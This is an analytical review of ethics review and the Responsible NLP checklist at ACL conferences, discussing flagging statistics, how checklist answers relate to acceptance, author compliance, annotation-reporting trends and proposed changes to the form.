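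A reviewer can hardly ignore a serious flaw just because the authors admit it, and the EMNLP 2022 chairs allowed for such cases. If the hate-speech authors claim in their abstract to detect abuse "on social media" but admit in the Limitations section that they tested on only one forum, a reviewer can reasonably ask them to narrow the abstract.

Serious ethical concerns go through a separate process. A reviewer or area chair flags the paper and gives a justification, and the ethics chairs decide whether it needs a full ethics review. If it does, they assign it to a specialist reviewer. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a huge majority of flagged papers came with no justification, or with one such as "None". Reviewers also flagged papers for a missing ethics section or a badly completed checklist, which are matters for the area chair.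 Problems with copyright or consent usually belong in the ordinary review, where the reviewer can ask the authors to fix them. The use of human annotators, a sensitive topic or a medical application does not justify a flag without a specific concern. Annotation of hate speech may justify one, because the material can traumatise annotators. The invented paper should therefore report both the warning in its instructions to workers and whether they could stop at any time without losing pay.

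Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers look for substantial issues, meaning an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of NLP research. They do not assess the science. They should relate each issue to the ACL's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. One example of a good review concerns researchers who deceived a website's moderators to obtain private posts and then released them with the user names. In an example of a bad review, the reviewer faults authors for paying less than £8.91 an hour, then the UK minimum wage, without asking where the annotators lived. The guidelines tell reviewers not to rely on national laws, which makes sense for an international society. The reference to current norms is more questionable, because if most researchers in the field underpay annotators, doing so falls within the norms.

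Ethics reviewers advise the program chairs, who make the decisions. At EMNLP 2022, technical reviewers flagged 150 papers, of which 22 received a full ethics review with two reviewers each. Another 22 had common problems, such as missing information on annotators' pay, which the ethics chairs raised with the authors directly. Among the papers that had passed technical review, the chairs recommended accepting 29 with comments and 15 on condition that the authors fixed the problems. They did not recommend rejecting any on ethical grounds. The authors made the changes to all 15 papers, and the ethics chairs checked them.

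*Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account of the next year. Reviewers flagged 218 papers, and 69 went through ethics review. Ethics reviewers cleared 20, recommended conditional acceptance for 43 and recommended rejecting six. The program chairs rejected one of those six because of the recommendation and accepted another despite it, and the other four were rejected on technical grounds. Most of the 43 were also rejected on technical grounds or withdrawn, and the remaining 16 were published after their authors fixed the problems.

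More recent figures come from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that ethics chairs complete so that their successors can estimate the workload:

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed for ethics | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51, including minor issues | 4 |
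| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The last column may overstate the number of papers that ethics review stopped. For EMNLP 2023, the chairs entered two rejections but remarked that no paper ended up rejected for ethical reasons, so some entries are probably only recommendations to reject. The zeros for EACL 2026 are also uncertain, because the ethics chair did not know whether area chairs had used the ethics reviews in their decisions. The table also leaves out rejections made outside the ethics process. Li and Ducel stress that ordinary reviewers and chairs may reject a paper for ethical reasons, and at ACL 2021 the ethics chairs let one such decision by an area chair stand.

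The share of flagged papers that went on to ethics review rose from 14% at ACL 2024 to 59% at ACL 2025. Of the 154 papers reviewed in 2025, 24 had no real issues and 68 had only minor ones, so the ethics chairs probably set a lower threshold, though reviewers may also have become better at flagging. ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* for that conference sets targets of 48 hours for the first screening and, where possible, two reviewers per paper. At this pace, ethics review can mainly make authors report what they paid or remove user names from a dataset before publication.

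### Publishing the answers

At NAACL 2022 and in ARR's early years, only the people involved in reviewing saw the completed checklists. The ACL 2023 chairs made them an official part of every published paper. Authors filled in a form, which they could update while preparing the final version, and the completed checklist appeared at the end of their paper in the ACL's online archive. Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues wrote that the change was meant to make NLP research more transparent and give authors a stronger incentive to put effort into reporting.

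The practice then lapsed until EMNLP 2025, although the call for papers from ACL Rolling Review (ARR) still names ACL 2025 as the conference that would resume it. ARR's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) argued that publication would let other researchers see how authors had handled ethical questions and which limitations they had acknowledged, and that authors might think more carefully if they knew this. Publication may also make some authors more guarded, because ARR can instruct its reviewers not to punish an honest No but has no such influence over later readers.

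## What studies found about compliance and usefulness

### Reviewers' ratings and acceptance rates

In surveys about the Responsible NLP checklist and the older Reproducibility Checklist, most reviewers found both checklists at least somewhat useful. Magnusson and colleagues report that at NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021, which used the older checklist, 17% of reviewers found the answers very useful for evaluating a submission, 60% somewhat useful and 23% not useful. The program chairs of ACL 2023 asked reviewers about the Responsible NLP checklist, and 18% rated it very useful, 67% somewhat useful and 14% not useful. Both surveys collected opinions, and neither group tested whether reviewers judge papers better when they can see the answers.

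Both groups also compared authors' answers with what happened to their papers. Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences in 2020 and 2021, excluding withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. When they grouped papers by the number of Yes answers, groups with more had higher acceptance rates. The number of Yes answers accounted for about half of the variation in these rates across the pooled data, and for 22 to 46% within single conferences. The difference for any single answer was very small. On average, papers with a Yes to a given question had an acceptance rate 0.9 percentage points above the overall 39.4%, and papers with a No had a rate 0.7 points below it.

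The trend did not hold for authors who answered Yes to every question. There were 664 such forms, and their papers had acceptance rates 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors were just trying to get past a compulsory form. They also take the low rates as a sign that reviewers judged the papers themselves, since a perfect-looking checklist did not help.

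The ACL 2023 chairs published acceptance rates for each question of the Responsible NLP checklist in their report on peer review, which ACL (2023) made an official part of the proceedings. A selection:

| Question | Authors answering Yes | Accepted if Yes | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, limitations | 97.7% | 47.6% | 17.1% |
| A3, "catch question" | 97.8% | 47.5% | 22.1% |
| C2, hyperparameters | 85.5% | 48.5% | 37.6% |
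| C1, computing budget | 78.6% | 49.0% | 39.4% |
| B2, licences | 37.8% | 52.5% | 43.5% |
| D2, recruitment and pay | 21.2% | 53.5% | 45.2% |
| A2, risks | 56.2% | 49.3% | 43.9% |
| A4, AI writing assistance | 7.3% | 41.3% | 47.4% |

The chairs' table gives 46.92% as the share of authors who answered Yes on limitations, but that is the overall acceptance rate, so it is almost certainly an error. The acceptance rates of the two groups average to 46.92% only if about 97.7% of authors answered Yes. The 30-point gap between the groups therefore depends on the other 2% or so of submissions, around a hundred papers.

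The catch question, about whether the abstract and introduction summarised the paper's main claims, helps to explain this gap. Some authors called it meaningless bureaucracy because everyone should answer Yes, but the chairs had included it to catch authors who filled in the form without reading it. The few authors who did not answer Yes had an acceptance rate 25 percentage points lower. Answering Yes cannot itself improve a paper, so the chairs concluded that people who are careless with the form are often careless in their research too.

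Carelessness could explain most of the gap for limitations as well. ACL 2023 required a Limitations section, so authors who did not answer Yes had either broken the rule or filled in the form incorrectly. The chairs still cited the gap as a reason to keep the section mandatory. One better reason is the finding that readers often could not have worked out the limitations themselves.

The smaller gaps are also harder to interpret because "otherwise" combines authors who answered No with authors who gave no answer, often because the question did not apply to them. Papers with human annotators had an acceptance rate of 52.1%, compared with 44.8% for the rest, so part of the 8-point gap for reporting pay is a gap between papers with and without annotators. Assuming everyone who answered Yes on pay also answered Yes to the parent question, the other papers with annotators had an acceptance rate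 of about 48%, which reduces the gap to 5 points. Even that could reflect better-funded or more experienced teams, which may both report pay and write stronger papers.

Disclosing AI writing assistance was the only checklist answer associated with a lower acceptance rate. Reviewers may have held the disclosure against authors, or authors who used such tools in early 2023 may have had weaker papers anyway. A conference would need an experiment to separate these explanations, such as reminding a random half of authors to add missing details before review.

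### How carefully authors complete the form

After ARR resumed publishing checklist answers with EMNLP 2025, Jinnath and Zhao collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. Of these papers, 1,809 were in the main track and 1,405 in Findings, the second publication track. They used a language model to read the forms and checked its output by hand for 71 papers, finding three errors in 2,911 items. In the main track, 58% of answers were Yes, 11% No and 31% N/A. Yes was most common for questions about limitations, artifacts and experiments, and much less common for questions about human annotators, partly because many papers use none.

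Question A2 asks whether the authors discussed the risks of their work. A No means only that the paper has no such discussion, which ACL Rolling Review accepts with a proper justification. But one study counted everyone in the main track who did not answer Yes to A2, 53% of authors, as having dismissed the risks of their work.

N/A is harder to defend, because A2 applies to every submission. Jinnath and Zhao counted 223 No answers to A2, about 12% of main-track papers, so most of the 53% probably answered N/A. That would be roughly 740 papers that did not have to give a reason. They consider neglecting risks a violation of the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. The figures do show that the question is easy to avoid, but calling this a violation goes too far, because the figures do not separate theoretical papers from papers on, say, identifying anonymous authors.

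Authors do not seem to have become more likely to answer Yes to A2, the question about risks. Based on the ACL 2023 chairs' figures, they did so for about 59% of accepted papers, compared with 47% in the main track of EMNLP 2025. The conferences and forms differed, so this is only weak evidence of a decline.

Jinnath and Zhao also examined 2,074 justifications for No answers in the main track. They judged about 45% inadequate because 213 were empty and 721 had between one and ten words. Length is a crude measure of quality, as they acknowledge. "Only used to correct grammar" has five words but may fully describe how an AI assistant was used, and 44% of the No justifications on AI use were that brief. Their appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but at eight words it would count as inadequate. A long answer can also be evasive.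 The empty justifications are the firmer finding, since ARR requires a reason for every No. They make up a tenth of the total and a sixth of the No answers on risks.

Some checklists also contained contradictions, such as a No to "Did you use or create scientific artifacts?" followed by a Yes to a subquestion about documenting them. The abstract gives the rate as 6% of all checklists, but the text reports contradictions in 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) and in 18.1% of Findings papers. The combined rate is about 16.6%, so the abstract's figure may be missing a digit. More than half of the main-track papers with contradictions had one in group B. Many of these are probably harmless, for example if authors thought "scientific artifacts" meant only new datasets and then cited the software they had used. A wrong No matters more in group D, where 77 papers had a contradiction, because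 a reviewer who sees that a paper had no human participants is unlikely to read the answer about ethics approval.

The Yes answers are the least understood part of the checklist. For each checklist, Jinnath and Zhao divided the number of section references by the number of different sections cited. The median was 2.25, and they called 132 checklists with a score above 4 problematic because reviewers would struggle to verify them. But a high score does not necessarily indicate a problem. Authors who put the budget, hyperparameters, statistics and software settings in one appendix will cite it four times, and ARR explicitly allows several answers to cite the same section. It matters more whether the cited sections contain the information. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors cited their Limitations section for A2 although it discussed only technical matters, but they did not check the Yes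 answers systematically.

All of these papers had been accepted. The forms for all submissions were probably worse than the ones studied, because ARR can desk-reject papers with systematically incomplete forms, and the careless forms in 2020, 2021 and 2023 were associated with lower acceptance rates. Jinnath and Zhao found similar answers in the main track and Findings, and concluded that the checklist does not indicate a paper's quality. Papers in both tracks had passed review, so the comparison leaves out the weakest submissions, which weakens it. ARR introduced the checklist to encourage responsible research and reporting, and never presented it as a way to rank papers.

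### Whether papers report more than before

The checklist can prompt some authors to add a missing detail even if many of the answers are careless. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare papers from before and after the checklist was introduced.

Magnusson and colleagues compared their data with fifty EMNLP 2018 papers that Dodge and colleagues had checked by hand. For accepted papers in 2020 and 2021, authors claimed to report eight of the ten comparable items more often than the 2018 papers had. But this compares authors' claims with a hand check, and claims tend to be higher. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, while reviewers confirmed it for only 27.7%. If NLP authors exaggerated to the same degree, the 47.5% of accepted papers whose authors claimed to link to code would fall to about 34%, barely above the 30% found in 2018. Other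 items rose from a much lower base, so some of the improvement is probably real. The improvement also seems to have come all at once. After Magnusson and colleagues set aside changes in the form itself, the share of each answer differed between the four conferences by 2.2 points on average and by 6.6 at most. They concluded that reporting had stagnated, though the data cover only about a year.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the Responsible NLP checklist in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, which examines what papers from 2018 to 2025 report about human annotation. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. On 72 tasks that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time,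 about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other.

Each task *t* receives a score for how completely the paper describes it:

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{|R_t|}{|A_t|}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of attributes that apply to the task and $R_t$ is the set of those that the paper reports. Ten attributes, including recruitment, training, pay and the number of annotators, apply to every task. Others depend on the task, such as agreement between annotators, which does not apply if there was only one. Subjective topics such as hate speech add five attributes about annotators' backgrounds. If a single hired annotator judges translations and the paper reports six of the ten attributes, the score is 0.6. If the same annotator labels hate speech and the paper reports only those six, the score is 6/15, or 0.4.

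Papers named the source of their annotators for 90.4% of tasks and the number of annotated items for 86.0%, but reported the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. These rates may be somewhat higher than in NLP as a whole, because authors who mention annotation in the abstract probably describe it more fully. Studies that used people to evaluate a model's output reported less than studies that used them to build a dataset, although such evaluations often support a paper's main claim.

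To test for an effect of the checklist, Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted an interrupted time series, a regression that allows both the level and the slope of a trend to change at a given date:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 P + \beta_3 tP + \varepsilon$$

Here *t* is the year, *P* is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 on, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. If *t* counts from 2022, $\beta_2$ is the jump in that year and $\beta_3$ is the change in how much scores rise each year. Scores had risen steadily since 2018. They shifted up modestly in 2022, which Kunilovskaya and colleagues did not consider evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and then rose more slowly than before.

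The study offers two explanations. The average may hide opposite trends in different kinds of annotation studies, or the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading, partly because of the NeurIPS 2021 checklist. The study also considers whether scores flattened because more papers now use annotators to evaluate models, but this is unlikely to be the whole reason, because scores for building datasets flattened at about the same time. EMNLP papers had high scores throughout, while ACL and NAACL papers started lower and caught up, so the checklist may have helped make reporting more uniform.

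However, a null result from eight yearly points is not strong evidence. With only four years on each side of 2022, a single unusual year can tilt the earlier line. Scores rose sharply around 2021 for some kinds of study, which makes the projected path steeper and the later years look worse by comparison. The conferences also adopted ARR at different times, so 2022 is only an approximate starting date. Part of the earlier rise may also be the effect of a checklist, because from EMNLP 2020 the Reproducibility Checklist had an item on describing new data, with annotators' instructions and quality control as examples.

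The score is also a blunt instrument for this purpose, because the checklist does not ask about many of the attributes in it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' comparison of individual attributes before and after 2022 is more informative:

| Attribute | Checklist question | Reported 2018–2021 | Reported 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines sufficient to repeat the task | D1 | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Pay, or that the work was unpaid | D2 | 37.5% | 63.3% |
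| Source of annotators | D2 | 86.9% | 91.7% |
| Gender | D5 | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Training | none | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | none | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Number of annotators | none | 49.5% | 68.4% |
| Annotators per item | none | 68.9% | 63.2% |

Reporting of guidelines and pay, which the checklist asks about, rose by 20 and 26 points, while reporting of training and language proficiency, which it does not mention, rose by 8 or 9. This would fit with the checklist prompting authors to add the details it names. But reporting of the number of annotators also rose by 19 points, although the checklist does not ask about it, and all these figures include any improvement that was already under way. The checklist may well have increased reporting of pay, but most of that effect would not show in a score where pay is only one of ten or more attributes.

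### Proposed changes to the form

Jinnath and Zhao recommend disabling all subquestions once an author answers No or N/A to the parent question. This would prevent contradictory answers, and ARR's October 2026 form takes a similar approach by letting authors skip groups that do not apply. However, it would not make the parent answers more accurate. Currently, if an author wrongly denies using artifacts but then answers B5, a reviewer can notice the contradiction. Disabling the subquestions would remove that clue, and a single mistaken or lazy No would remove up to six questions. A warning to recheck the parent answer would keep the benefit and avoid much of this risk.

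They also want the form to reject empty justifications, and they propose a minimum word count in their abstract. Rejecting empty justifications is easy and would have affected 213 answers in the main track of EMNLP 2025. A minimum length would affect hundreds more, but many authors would just pad answers that were already sufficient. Both rules would also make answering "No" more work than answering "N/A", which needs no explanation, so some authors would probably switch to "N/A". The obvious countermeasure is to require a reason for "N/A" on the two questions in group A, which apply to everyone.

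Their remaining proposal is that reviewers look more closely at the answers on risks, especially when the paper does not discuss any. It is the only one of the three that involves someone judging what the authors wrote, and it could cover the hundreds of papers with an unexplained N/A. But it would take volunteers' time, and reviewers already flag many papers for ethics review without saying why. People writing theoretical papers might also add a stock paragraph on misuse to be safe, which would raise the share of Yes answers without anyone having thought harder about risks.

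Kunilovskaya and colleagues focus more on the papers than on the form, and recommend that authors report the relevant details for every annotation task. The checklist has only one set of answers per paper, but the papers in their sample had an average of 1.66 tasks. Authors who paid crowdworkers to build a dataset and then asked colleagues to rate the model's output can truthfully answer Yes on pay without mentioning the colleagues. Repeating group D for each task would fix this, but it would also make the form longer, and tired authors may fill it in even less carefully.

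None of these changes would establish whether a Yes answer is true. Magnusson and colleagues recommended making the answers public, which ARR now does, and combining self-reports with manual audits of papers. They also proposed letting authors submit the checklist, appendices and code a week after the main deadline, to give them time to answer accurately. Publication makes audits much easier, and Jinnath and Zhao have released a dataset that links the answers to the text of the cited sections. Researchers could draw a random sample from it and check how often those sections contain the promised GPU-hours, licences and wages. A tool like the one built by Galarnyk and colleagues could help find doubtful cases, but people would have to decide them.
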